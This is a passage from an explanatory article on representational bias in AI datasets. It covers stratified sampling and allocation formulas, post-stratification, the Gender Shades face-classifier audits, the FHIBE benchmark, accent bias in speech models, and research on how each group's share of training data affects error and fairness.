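# Representational bias in AI training and test data: what stratified sampling and filtering can and cannot correct

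## What a dataset samples and how stratification corrects it

Representational bias occurs when a group of people, or material by or about that group, is scarcer or more distorted in a dataset than in the population the dataset should represent. Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) system on one set of data and test it on another, so if a group is missing from both, the system can serve that group poorly and still get excellent scores. Developers mostly use two remedies, stratified sampling and curation. Stratified sampling, which survey statisticians developed in the early twentieth century, sets how much of the data comes from each group. Curation means deciding what to include in a dataset and what to remove, and in practice much of it consists of removing harmful material.

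### Scarce groups and distorted groups

Collecting more data from a group can correct scarcity, but not distorted labels. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects images of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. Her colleague has records of job candidates, each rated by a human assessor, and his model marks women as unsuitable more often than men. He also collects more data on women, but his model does not improve because the new ratings have the same fault as the old ones. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" only for scarcity and treat the faulty ratings as measurement error, but for the women in the two datasets, both are failures of representation.

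A group can fill a large part of a text dataset and still be misrepresented. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text that developers scrape from the web, usually without a record of who wrote it. When a passage names a group, its author may be a member or an outsider describing the group. Wang, Morgenstern and a co-author (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that a model trained on this mixture will tend to produce what outsiders think of a group when a user prompts it to answer as a member. They compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models misportrayed groups in the predicted way and also flattened them, making their members look more alike than they are.

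Accurate data can also be unwelcome, a separate problem that Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. If 5% of the people in a collection of chief executive photographs are women, the collection matches the world, and there is nothing for a sampling method to correct. Whether an image search should show that proportion is a question of values. Suresh and Guttag note that Google changed its results to show more women.

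### How a group becomes scarce

Internet access sets an early limit on what a dataset samples, since so much data comes from the web. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 and that 2 billion remain offline. People who are offline differ systematically from those online. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), a report on the same figures for the news agency Xinhua, gives the breakdown: 93% of people in high-income countries are online and 32% in low-income countries, 82% of city dwellers and 63% of rural people, and 86% of those aged 15 to 24 and 74% of everyone else. The gap between men (79%) and women (74%) is smaller. These figures count anyone who uses the internet, including people who read but seldom post and so leave little data to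 scrape.

The way researchers recruit people can also leave groups out. Data collected through smartphone apps will underrepresent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones, and a medical dataset may include only patients judged ill enough to send for screening. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a study of teenage drug use that asks only high-school students and so misses dropouts and the home-schooled. It also argues more generally that data scientists seldom control how their data is collected. They work with "found data", which somebody else gathered for another purpose without checking which groups it reached.

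ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers used for years to train and compare image classifiers. About 45% of its images come from the United States, and most of the rest come from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe. China accounts for 1% and India for 2.1%, although the two countries hold more than a third of the world's people. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures from Pakistan and India than on Western ones for several categories, including "bridegroom".

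Even if every person has the same chance of entering a dataset, a small group will still make up a small part of it. Shahbazi and colleagues imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 60 in which pregnant people make up 5%, exactly as in the population. The model has few pregnant patients to learn from and will probably be less reliable for them. This is why *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) lists two separate measures. Representation rate compares shares, while data coverage measures whether each group reaches a minimum number of examples. If a dataset needs 200 cases of each kind and has 150 of moderate severity, that category has too little coverage, whatever its share in the population. Random sampling can get the representation rate right, but fixing coverage requires deliberately collecting more from the small group or building a much larger dataset.

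### Stratified sampling, step by step

In 1895, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed that governments could survey part of the population instead of counting everybody, and some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. By the 1920s, the debate was about how to choose that part. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) gave stratified sampling its modern form. An earlier treatment by the British statistician A. L. Bowley had assumed that each group's share of the sample must be proportionate to its size. Neyman removed this restriction, which is why researchers today can deliberately oversample a minority within a stratified design.

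The procedure begins by dividing the population into strata, groups that do not overlap and that together include everyone: age bands, say, or countries. The researcher next decides how many people or items to take from each stratum, which statisticians call the allocation, and draws that number at random within each one. To get a figure for the whole population, the researcher multiplies each stratum's average by that stratum's share of the population and adds up the results:

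estimate for the population = Σ (population share of stratum h) × (average in stratum h)

Suppose 90% of a system's users belong to one group and 10% to another. The system errs on 2% of the larger group's cases and 20% of the smaller group's, and a tester who knows neither rate can check 1,000 cases. A simple random sample will contain about 100 cases from the smaller group. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n for an error rate p measured on n cases. *Stratified Samples* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2012) gives the exact version, with n − 1 in place of n and a correction for small populations. For 100 cases and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the tester could easily find a rate of 13% or 27%. If the tester instead uses equal allocation, taking 500 cases from each group,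 the standard error for the smaller group drops to about 1.8 points.

The 1,000 cases no longer reflect the mix of users. Their raw error rate is about 11%, halfway between 2% and 20%, which greatly overstates the system's error rate for its users as a whole. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of users corrects this: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

Proportional and equal allocation are not the only choices. What is now called Neyman allocation aims at the most precise estimate for the population as a whole, and it makes each stratum's sample proportional to the stratum's size N(h) times the standard deviation S(h) of whatever is under study there:

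n(h) = n × N(h)S(h) / Σ N(k)S(k)

A group whose results vary more gets more than its proportionate share of the sample. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.14 for the larger group and 0.40 for the smaller, so the larger group gets 759 cases and the smaller gets 241.

| How the 1,000 cases are split | Larger group | Smaller group | Standard error, smaller group | Standard error, all users |
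|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 900 | about 100 | 4.0 points | 0.60 points |
| Proportional allocation | 900 | 100 | 4.0 points | 0.58 points |
| Neyman allocation | 759 | 241 | 2.6 points | 0.52 points |
| Equal allocation | 500 | 500 | 1.8 points | 0.59 points |

The last column hardly changes because stratification makes the overall estimate more precise only to the extent that the strata differ in what is measured, and rates of 2% and 20% are too close to help much. *Stratified Sampling* (2025), a university lecture on allocation, works through an example of two equally large strata with rates of 10% and 90%, where proportional allocation cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a factor of 2.78. Few AI systems fail 90% of the time for any group. For testers, the main benefit is a more precise estimate for the smaller group, which equal allocation provides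 with almost no loss of precision in the overall estimate.

Neyman allocation requires knowing the standard deviations beforehand. If the tester in the example guessed the two error rates the wrong way round, the formula would assign 963 cases to the larger group and 37 to the smaller, and the standard error for all users would rise to 0.77 points, worse than with a simple random sample. The lecture therefore recommends the method only to people who are confident of their figures, and a tester meeting a new system usually isn't. A refinement divides each stratum's sample size by the square root of the cost per case, so a group whose members cost four times as much to recruit gets half the cases it otherwise would. This is sensible for a fixed budget, but it means sampling fewer of the people who are hard to reach.

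Whether the sample with 500 from each group is "representative" depends on what the word means. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace how it came to mean a typical case, a miniature of the population and broad coverage, among other things. Neyman applied the word to the sampling method rather than the sample, so a lopsided sample is acceptable as long as the chances of selection are known and the estimate accounts for them. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), which deals with AI systems for detecting skin cancer, sorts the uses of the word in a similar way and warns that even a flawless sample of one population guarantees nothing about how a model will perform on another.

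### Weighting afterwards, and quotas

Researchers often don't stratify in advance, or they hear back from only some of the people they sampled. Post-stratification corrects the proportions afterward by giving each respondent a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. *Post-Stratification Challenges* (Junker, 2012) uses a fictional survey of students' working hours, in which 20 of 100 students replied. Eight of the 20 were men in engineering, more than their share of the university, so each gets a weight of 0.77. Men from the liberal arts were underrepresented, and the two who replied each get a weight of 1.90. Weighting changes the average from 30.05 hours a week to 29.91.

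Weighting makes the two men count for more, but the sample still has only two men, so if they are unusual, they distort the estimate more. Weighting also assumes that within each group, those who answered resemble those who did not. If the busiest students were too busy to reply, weighting by sex and college cannot make up for their absence. Finer groups make the assumption more plausible, but some soon have no respondents. Junker crosses five years of study with seven schools to get 35 groups, and expects a sample of about 100 to leave some of them empty.

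Many AI researchers recruit participants through online panels, which usually use quota sampling. This resembles stratified sampling but lacks its random draw. The researcher sets a number for each group, such as women over 60 or men under 30, and the panel company admits volunteers until each quota is full. The sample has the right proportions, but nobody knows what chance each person had of being included, and the formulas for standard errors require those chances. Volunteers may also differ from the rest of their group, since a 70-year-old who fills in web surveys is perhaps not much like other 70-year-olds.

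In the 1920s Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose which part of the 1921 Italian census to keep, because the original sheets were to be destroyed. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of certain known characteristics matched those of Italy as a whole, hoping that the other characteristics would match as well. Neyman examined this kind of purposive selection in a 1934 paper and found its assumptions weak, because the method depends on a regular relation between the known characteristics and the unknown ones. Brewer's history of survey sampling describes a steady movement towards random selection in the two decades after 1925. Online panels have brought purposive selection back, mainly because it is cheap and quick. Matching a panel to the population on age and sex does not guarantee that it matches on other characteristics, just as matching the known averages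 did not guarantee this for the Italian districts.

### People, material and questions

The discussion so far has treated datasets as samples of people, but many AI datasets, such as web corpora, are samples of text or images. These correspond only loosely to people, since a few prolific authors may supply most of the text in a language and, as Wang and Morgenstern point out, much of what mentions a group comes from outside it. *SoUnD Framework*, a scheme by Díaz, Dev and colleagues for auditing such collections, therefore examines who is in the data and what content is in it separately, and then how the two are associated. A group may appear often but mostly alongside violent or sexual content, which a count of its appearances would not reveal.

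A benchmark, the fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models, samples neither people nor text in this sense. It samples questions. People in different places, jobs and stages of life bring different questions to a chatbot, and how well the chatbot serves a group depends on which ones they bring. The average quality of the answers that group g receives is

Q(g) = Σ s(g,t) × q(g,t)

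where the sum runs over topics t, s(g,t) is the share of the group's questions that falls on topic t, and q(g,t) is the quality of the answers that the group gets on that topic. The shares taken together are the group's question mix.

Suppose a model answers 90% of programming questions well and 60% of farming questions, no matter who asks. One group asks 80% of its questions about programming and 20% about farming, and gets good answers 84% of the time. Another group has the reverse mix and gets good answers 66% of the time. A benchmark with equal numbers of programming and farming questions would give 75% for both groups and miss the 18-point gap. Quality can also differ within a topic. If the second group farms crops about which the model learned little, and gets good answers to only half of its farming questions, its average falls to 58%. An analyst who knows each group's mix of topics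 and how often it gets good answers on each topic can split the gap between groups into a part due to the mix and a part due to answer quality.

Stratifying people does not fix either factor by itself. If a developer recruits judges in proportion from every country but shows them all the same list of prompts, the list still determines the mix, and the more varied audience does not improve the model's answers. Stratified recruitment does help with measurement if the recruits bring their own questions, but the samples for less common topics are still small. If five hundred people ask one question each, only about ten questions will be on a topic that makes up 2% of their mix, which is far too few to measure how well the model handles it.

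Curators change what a dataset contains by choosing sources, dropping duplicates or running filters. A filter is an automatic rule or classifier that removes items, such as a list of banned words or a model trained to recognise pornography. Curation is well suited to correcting distortion, because deleting abusive text about a group changes how the group appears, which resampling from the same source cannot do. But a filter that removes a group's own writing more often than other people's also shrinks that group's share of the remaining data, and no filter can add data that nobody collected. Díaz and colleagues recommend that developers check which people appear alongside which content before filtering or rebalancing. They warn that many of these checks rely on classifiers with biases of their own, such as those that guess a person's age from a photograph.

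### Which population?

All of these methods require a defined target population. Without one, there are no shares to weight by, and a claim that a sample or a model is representative has no definite meaning. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) examined how often researchers name a target population. It reviewed 211 papers, all available before December 2024, that studied large language models with some attention to demographic groups, such as whether a model can stand in for survey respondents or gives equally good advice to different people. It found no target population in 75 of the papers (36%). Another 26% dealt explicitly with the United States alone, and 16% did so implicitly, by using categories such as "Republican" or "Native American". About 18% named a population beyond the United States, and 4% tried to cover the whole world.

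Overall, 29% of the papers concluded that the models represent people well, 34% that they do so in part, and 32% that they do not. Among papers that named no population, 45% were positive, while in the other categories the share ranged from 11% for global studies to 23% for studies of populations such as Germans or Indians. Vagueness about the population does not fully explain this gap, because many of the papers that named none proposed a technique for reducing bias, and the reviewers counted such a paper as positive if the technique worked.

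Other omissions suggest the same thing, however. Of the papers with a positive conclusion, 30% did not break their results down by group, compared with 10% of those with a negative one. Among papers that found models representative by race, 47% never listed the races they had studied, compared with 9% of papers that found the opposite. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a later study of models prompted to answer as members of demographic groups, cites the review as grounds for caution about favourable results. The reviewed studies also seldom included small groups, and only 22% of the 211 papers included any gender category besides male and female.

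## Balanced test sets for faces and voices

Some AI systems perform a single task for everyone. A gender classifier, for instance, labels a photograph of a face "male" or "female". Because there is only one question, all groups have the same question mix, and the quality of service a group gets is the system's accuracy on its members. Face analysis is an easy case for stratified testing because a tester who collects enough faces from each group can measure that accuracy directly.

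### The Gender Shades audit

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered gender classifiers to software developers, and none documented how well its classifier did on existing test sets. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) compared the three classifiers' errors on men and women with lighter and darker skin.

No test set of the time suited the purpose. IJB-A, a collection of 500 public figures that the US government released in 2015, was meant to be geographically diverse, but 80% of the people in it had lighter skin. Only 22 of them (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a larger set from 2014, 86% had lighter skin. Many face collections are built by running a face detector on web photographs, so people whom the detector misses never enter the test. IJB-A's makers avoided detectors for this reason, but their set was still unbalanced.

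Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments. They chose parliaments with many women, from countries at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Rwanda had the highest proportion of women in parliament in the world, and Senegal and South Africa ranked next in Africa. Iceland, Finland and Sweden supplied most of the lighter faces. Because the balance came from the choice of countries rather than a random draw, the benchmark resembles Gini and Galvani's Italian districts more than a stratified sample in Neyman's sense. It cannot be used to estimate an error rate for any country's population, but it has enough people in each of the four groups to compare them.

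A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because people Americans class as Black vary widely in skin colour, and racial categories differ between countries. They inferred each person's gender from their name, title (such as "Mr") and appearance.

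The table gives the share of each group that the products misclassified in April and May 2017.

| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the benchmark | 100% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Microsoft's errors | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++'s errors | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
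| IBM's errors | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would think that the products were right 88% to 94% of the time. IBM's was in fact wrong about one darker-skinned woman in three and one lighter-skinned man in 300. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark and accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. (Weighting the four group rates by their shares reproduces the overall rate for Microsoft and IBM. For Face++ it gives 9.2%, slightly below the published 10.0%.)

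An unbalanced test set would have hidden even more. If the products had made errors at the same rates for each group on a set with IJB-A's proportions, their overall error rates would have been about 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM. IJB-A also has only 22 darker-skinned women, too few to measure their error rate reliably. With an error rate like IBM's, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the roughly 270 in the new benchmark.

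Breaking the results down by one characteristic at a time can also mislead. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.7% of lighter-skinned people, but nearly all its errors on darker faces were women whom it took for men. It classified darker-skinned men more accurately than any other group, so the gap between the two rates did not reflect a general difficulty with dark skin.

Almost all the darker faces came from African parliaments and most of the lighter ones from European parliaments, whose portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose. The difference in error rates might therefore have come from the photography. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed South Africa separately, because its portraits were good and its parliament had members of both skin groups. The pattern held, with the three products misclassifying between 24% and 36% of South Africa's darker-skinned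 women and none of its lighter-skinned women. The result for lighter-skinned women is less certain than it looks, because there were only about 27 of them. A product that erred on 10% of such faces would still have about a 6% chance of getting all 27 right.

The audit measured the gap but could not establish its cause, because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not be the whole cause, and that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data. Each company had also set a threshold, the score at which the answer switches from "male" to "female". All three products made far more errors on women than on men, as they would if their thresholds were set too far towards "male".

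### The follow-up audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reran the same benchmark on new versions of the three products, all released within seven months of the first audit. Overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Microsoft had started at 6.3% overall and 20.8% for darker-skinned women, so even the smallest reductions would leave it at no more than about 0.6% and 3%. IBM and Face++ had started higher, and even the largest reduction would leave them misclassifying about 4% of darker-skinned women.

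The second audit added two companies that the first had not named, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's product misclassified 8.7% of all faces and 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 6.6% and 22.5%. These error rates are close to those of the three named companies in 2017, which suggests that the industry was not fixing the problem on its own and that publicity made a difference.

That inference is reasonable but uncertain. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos on the benchmark in 2017, so we can't tell whether they had improved less than the others or had only started from a worse position. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose the companies they named at random. They picked Microsoft and IBM partly because both had invested heavily in AI, and such companies might have improved sooner anyway.

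It is even less clear what the companies changed. They could have added photographs of darker-skinned women to their training data, adopted a better model or moved the threshold. Moving the threshold alone would reduce errors on women but add errors on men, and overall error fell so much that the companies probably did more than that. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that a balanced test can prompt improvement, but it provides little evidence that balanced training data produces it. Testing that would require experiments in which only the data changes. The companies could also have downloaded the benchmark and tuned their products to its formal portraits. Success on such portraits doesn't guarantee success on blurred images from security cameras.

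### Finer labels and consent

The audit's categories were crude. Its two genders matched the only two answers the products could give, and the companies did not explain whether those answers referred to sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that this leaves out transgender people. They also point out that the Fitzpatrick scale is skewed towards lighter skin, with three of its six types covering people seen as White and the other three covering most of the world. Merging the six types into two reduced the effect of labelling mistakes, since a judge working from a photograph can easily be off by one type, but it hid any differences within each group.

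Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which *Nature* published in November 2025, addresses some of these problems. It contains more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Participants supplied much of the information about themselves, so the labels depend less on strangers' judgements of their faces. Testers can also examine recorded factors such as camera hardware, lighting and distance from the camera, according to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025). They can therefore compare faces of different skin colours photographed in similar light, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had to rely on a single country with suitable portraits for this comparison.

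FHIBE's developers compared it with 27 existing datasets. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2025), a summary of the research in Japanese, reports that FHIBE did better on diversity and consent and included a notably higher proportion of people who are usually underrepresented. The developers also found that it can reveal a wider range of biases in existing computer vision models than earlier datasets could. But it was difficult and expensive to make, and it is small for its breadth. Its two thousand people come from 81 places, an average of about 25 per place, which is fewer than the 27 lighter-skinned women in the South African results. Testers can compare continents or skin tones, but if they divide people by both country and gender, most groups will be too small to support a conclusion.

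### The surveillance objection

A group can be underrepresented in test data and still be a frequent target of the technology. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a year-long investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans, and to run face recognition searches on them, than other people. Police face recognition networks already covered at least 117 million Americans. One objection to collecting more data on underrepresented groups is therefore that it puts more of their members' faces into databases and helps build systems that can identify and track the rest of the group more reliably.

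Consent is a good reply to the first half of the objection. Researchers assembled many earlier collections by copying photographs from the web, mostly without consent or payment, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). Sony paid FHIBE's volunteers and told them about the risks beforehand. PhoneWorld's *Sony AI Launches FHIBE* reports that they can have their data removed at any time, although it is hard to remove data from copies of a public dataset that others have already downloaded.

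But if the images of 2,000 consenting participants help a company build a more accurate face recognition system, the police can use it on people who never agreed to anything. The usual counterargument is that inaccurate systems do harm too. Buolamwini and Gebru give the example of a person wrongly accused of a crime because software matched the wrong face to security footage with high confidence. Which danger is greater depends largely on whether poor accuracy would stop the police from using a system. Better accuracy spares innocent people if the police would use the system anyway, but it removes an obstacle to surveillance if a bad test result would have stopped them from buying it.

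The objection is weaker against test data than against training data. A few hundred people from each group were enough to expose the gaps in 2017, and a tester can publish such results without helping anyone close the gaps. Sony AI also reports that a lack of ethically collected data has led some developers not to check for bias at all.

### Voices and accents

Testers can control more with voices than with faces. Photographs of two people differ in pose, lighting and much else besides skin colour, but two speakers can read out the same sentence. Speech recognition, which turns speech into text, is again the same task for everyone, and the main difficulty is finding enough speakers of each accent. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognition systems, recently added private recordings in five accents, which makes it hard for developers to tune their systems to the test.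 Bezzam (2026) announced two more accents in November 2026 in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*.

Some newer speech systems take in a speaker's face along with the voice. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam, 2026) paired the same audio with different faces, so differences in voice could not affect the results. Transcription error varied by up to 4.05 percentage points with the gender and ethnicity of the face.

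Audio language models, chatbots that answer speech, are harder to assess because an answer can be less helpful without being wrong. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) put the same words to three such models in six accents and two genders, for a total of 2,880 interactions, and used another language model to score the answers. Speakers with Eastern European accents got less helpful answers. In LFM2-Audio, the model with the widest spread, their answers scored 0.59 points below those given to speakers with southern British accents, while in Qwen3-Omni the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring accents was 0.14. Two of the three models transcribed all the accents about equally well, so mishearing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tone hardly varied, and 88% of respectfulness comparisons were ties. But these effects are fragile, because no accent differed significantly from mainstream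 American English when the scoring model picked the best and worst answers from a set instead of scoring each one.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken exam questions balanced by accent and gender, and found them "relatively robust to demographic factors". One model answered between 78.75% and 80.5% of the English questions correctly across American, British and Indian voices of both genders. Reversing the order of the answer options changed its score more than accent did, lowering it by up to 5.25 points.

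Speech synthesis is a cheap way to produce one test sentence in many accents, but the accents may not be convincing. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), listeners judged stock voices from ElevenLabs and Speechify. Only 12% agreed that ElevenLabs' Indian voices sounded Indian, and 10% that its African voices sounded African, while all agreed that its American voices sounded American. For Speechify, the figures were 67%, 78% and 98%. A test that uses unconvincing voices could find no bias only because the model was never given the accent in question.

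*VIBE* (2026) avoids this problem by using recordings of real people. It tested 12 audio models on five open-ended tasks and measured how much the distribution of their answers changed with the speaker's accent. As a check, it repeated the test on a second collection of recordings with different accents and more varied sentences. This collection had only 24 speakers, so each accent was represented by a handful of people, but the models ranked similarly by bias (a rank correlation of 0.76).

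In both collections, accent made the most difference when the models gave advice and the least when they reviewed job candidates. In the second collection, the average scores were 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate reviews. The exam test may have found so little accent bias because an exam question has the same correct answer whoever asks it, while advice leaves a model more room to act on assumptions about the speaker. For a system with many uses, the amount of accent bias people encounter therefore depends on the mix of questions they ask, which a test that uses the same script for every accent cannot measure.

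## Changing each group's share of the training data

The face audits left open whether balanced training data closes the gaps between groups. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, tested this directly on five prediction tasks with two groups each. They trained the same kind of model many times on datasets of the same size, varying one group's share of the examples from 0% to 100%.

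### A group's own examples and everybody else's

Rolf and colleagues describe the results with a formula. With the symbols simplified, a model's error on group g is roughly

error(g) = a(g) × n(g)^(−p) + b(g) × n^(−q) + c(g)

Here n(g) is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total across all groups. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate for each task and group.

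The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. It is large when the model has to learn something specific to the group. The second term covers what the groups have in common, so examples from any group reduce it. The constant c is the error that remains however much data the developer adds, perhaps because the records leave out something important. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the first two terms shrink as data is added. When p is 0.5, halving the first term takes four times as many examples from the group.

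If a developer trains a separate model for each group, data from other groups cannot help, so b is zero. If the groups do not differ in anything relevant to the task, a is zero and only the total number of examples matters. Most tasks fall between these extremes. When the size of the dataset is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so changing the shares affects only the first term, and giving one group more examples leaves fewer for the others.

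One of the five tasks, CIFAR-4, uses small photographs of birds, horses, cars and planes. The model must tell whether the subject of each photograph travels by air or by land, and the two groups are animals and vehicles. For both groups, b was practically zero. Each doubling of the number of animal pictures cut the reducible part of the error on animals by about 28%, while adding vehicle pictures had almost no effect on it.

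Goodreads book reviews gave a different result. The model predicts a reviewer's star rating, and the groups are reviews of history books and reviews of fantasy books. For history, doubling the total number of reviews shrank the shared term by about 23%, while doubling the number of history reviews shrank the group's own term by only 5%. Readers presumably praise and complain in similar words across genres, so a fantasy review is nearly as useful as another history review.

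To test whether a developer can tell beforehand which kind of task they have, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre to choose the shares for a larger dataset. On average, the chosen shares gave the worse-served genre a lower error than equal or proportional shares did. But when they repeated the pilot ten times, the recommended share for one of the genres in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. They warn against reading much into the exact constants they fitted, since quite different values can fit the same results.

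The formula also gives the shares that minimise the average error over the whole population. If the groups are equally hard to learn, each group's share of the data should be proportional to

(its share of the population)^(1/(p + 1))

Because p is positive, this power is below 1, and small groups get more than their population share. With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data. Neyman allocation would give the same group 10% of a test sample if results vary equally in both groups. The two allocations differ because the variance of a survey estimate weights each group's variance by the square of its population share, whereas a model's average error weights each group's error by the share itself.

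So a developer who cares only about average error still has a reason to oversample minorities. Oversampling them further often raises average error only slightly. In the experiments, average error changed little across a wide middle range of shares, while each group's error changed considerably. On CIFAR-4, average error rose steeply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images.

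Reweighting, which makes a scarce group's examples count for more, helped most when the group had almost no examples. It helped less than having suitable shares to begin with, and on Goodreads it increased the error. A heavier weight adds no new information, as with the two liberal arts students in Junker's survey.

More data can even do harm, which the formula does not allow for. Another of the five datasets, ISIC, pools photographs of skin lesions from several medical studies, and the model must tell malignant ones from benign. Of the 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Leaving that study out raised the model's score on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. (The score is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.)

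### Representative data and fair results

Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* that, in their experiments, more representative training sets often produced less fair classifiers, and taking more examples from an underrepresented group could leave that group worse off. They call a dataset representative when its group shares are close to a chosen target, and a classifier fair when it performs about equally well for each group.

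They explain the tension with a classifier that uses one variable. Suppose a bank approves a loan when an applicant's credit score passes a threshold. Each group has its own right threshold, which the bank must estimate from past customers in that group. Scores predict repayment imperfectly, and more so in some groups than in others. Call the size of this noise σ. The estimated threshold typically misses the right one by an amount proportional to σ divided by the square root of the number of customers, and the expected gap between groups 0 and 1 is

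gap = √(2/π) × (σ(0)/√n(0) − σ(1)/√n(1))

The gap closes when n(0)/n(1) = σ(0)²/σ(1)². A group whose repayments are twice as noisy as the other's needs four times as many examples, regardless of its size in the population.

If a population is 90% one group and 10% another, a representative training set of 1,000 examples has 900 from the larger group and 100 from the smaller. If both groups are equally noisy, the typical error is three times as large for the smaller group, and closing the gap requires 500 examples from each. If one group is twice as noisy as the other, it needs 800 of the 1,000 examples, even if it is the larger group. This helps to explain why methods that kept adding data from whichever group was doing worse often ended up oversampling the majority. In this example, the representative split equalises the typical errors only if the larger group is exactly three times as noisy.

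These results are consistent with those of Rolf and colleagues. The error in the loan example is a special case of their formula, with b and c at zero and p at 0.5, and both papers conclude that population shares are seldom the best shares for training. But Rolf and colleagues look at the size of each group's error, while Borza and colleagues look at the difference in error between groups. That difference can stay the same when one group's error falls, because the other group's error has fallen too. It can also shrink without either group benefiting, because the better-served group's error has risen.

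The experiments agree more than their abstracts suggest. Borza and colleagues trained classifiers to predict recovery in intensive care from samples of 2,000 patient records. When they drew patients at random within each group, increasing a group's share improved its results or at least did not harm them. The two age groups got equally good predictions with at least one mix of patients, but for ethnicity and for gender, one group got better predictions whatever the mix.

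Both teams also used Adult Income, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. In the fit by Rolf and colleagues, doubling the number of women shrank the women's own term by about 1%. Borza and colleagues found that the shares of men and women made little difference unless one sex was nearly absent. They narrowed the gap by allowing the model more and deeper decision trees, which up to a point also made it more accurate overall.

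The two teams differ on how a developer obtains the extra data. A medical project usually recruits through hospitals because it cannot pick patients individually from a national list, so to enrol more members of a group it turns to hospitals that treat many of them. Borza and colleagues simulated this and found that, for ethnicity and gender, raising a group's share above its level in the test data made predictions worse for every group, including the favoured one. Hospitals differ in more than their mix of patients, so a dataset with the desired shares may come to reflect the practices of a few hospitals. The skin lesion study that lowered the score in *Representation Matters* is a similar case, and quota samples have the same weakness.

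### What a group appears with

A picture collection with equal numbers of men and women can still show the men as pilots and the women as flight attendants. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested whether balancing the data can also correct such associations. CLIP models learn, from pictures and their captions on the web, which text goes with which picture. People use them to label and search images, and developers build them into other systems. The team trained more than 150 CLIP models, most of them on a billion picture-caption pairs.

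They measured two biases. Representation bias, in their usage, is a tendency to favour "man" over "woman", or the reverse, for pictures that contain no evidence either way. Association bias is a link between gender and something else, in this case occupation. To balance the data, they removed about 10% of the picture-caption pairs, choosing them so that men and women appeared equally often and occupation was no longer correlated with gender. Software guessed the gender from the picture and the caption, so its mistakes affect the balancing. A second version also removed the correlation between gender and some forty everyday objects, such as briefcases and tools. They reasoned that a model might connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men in other pictures.

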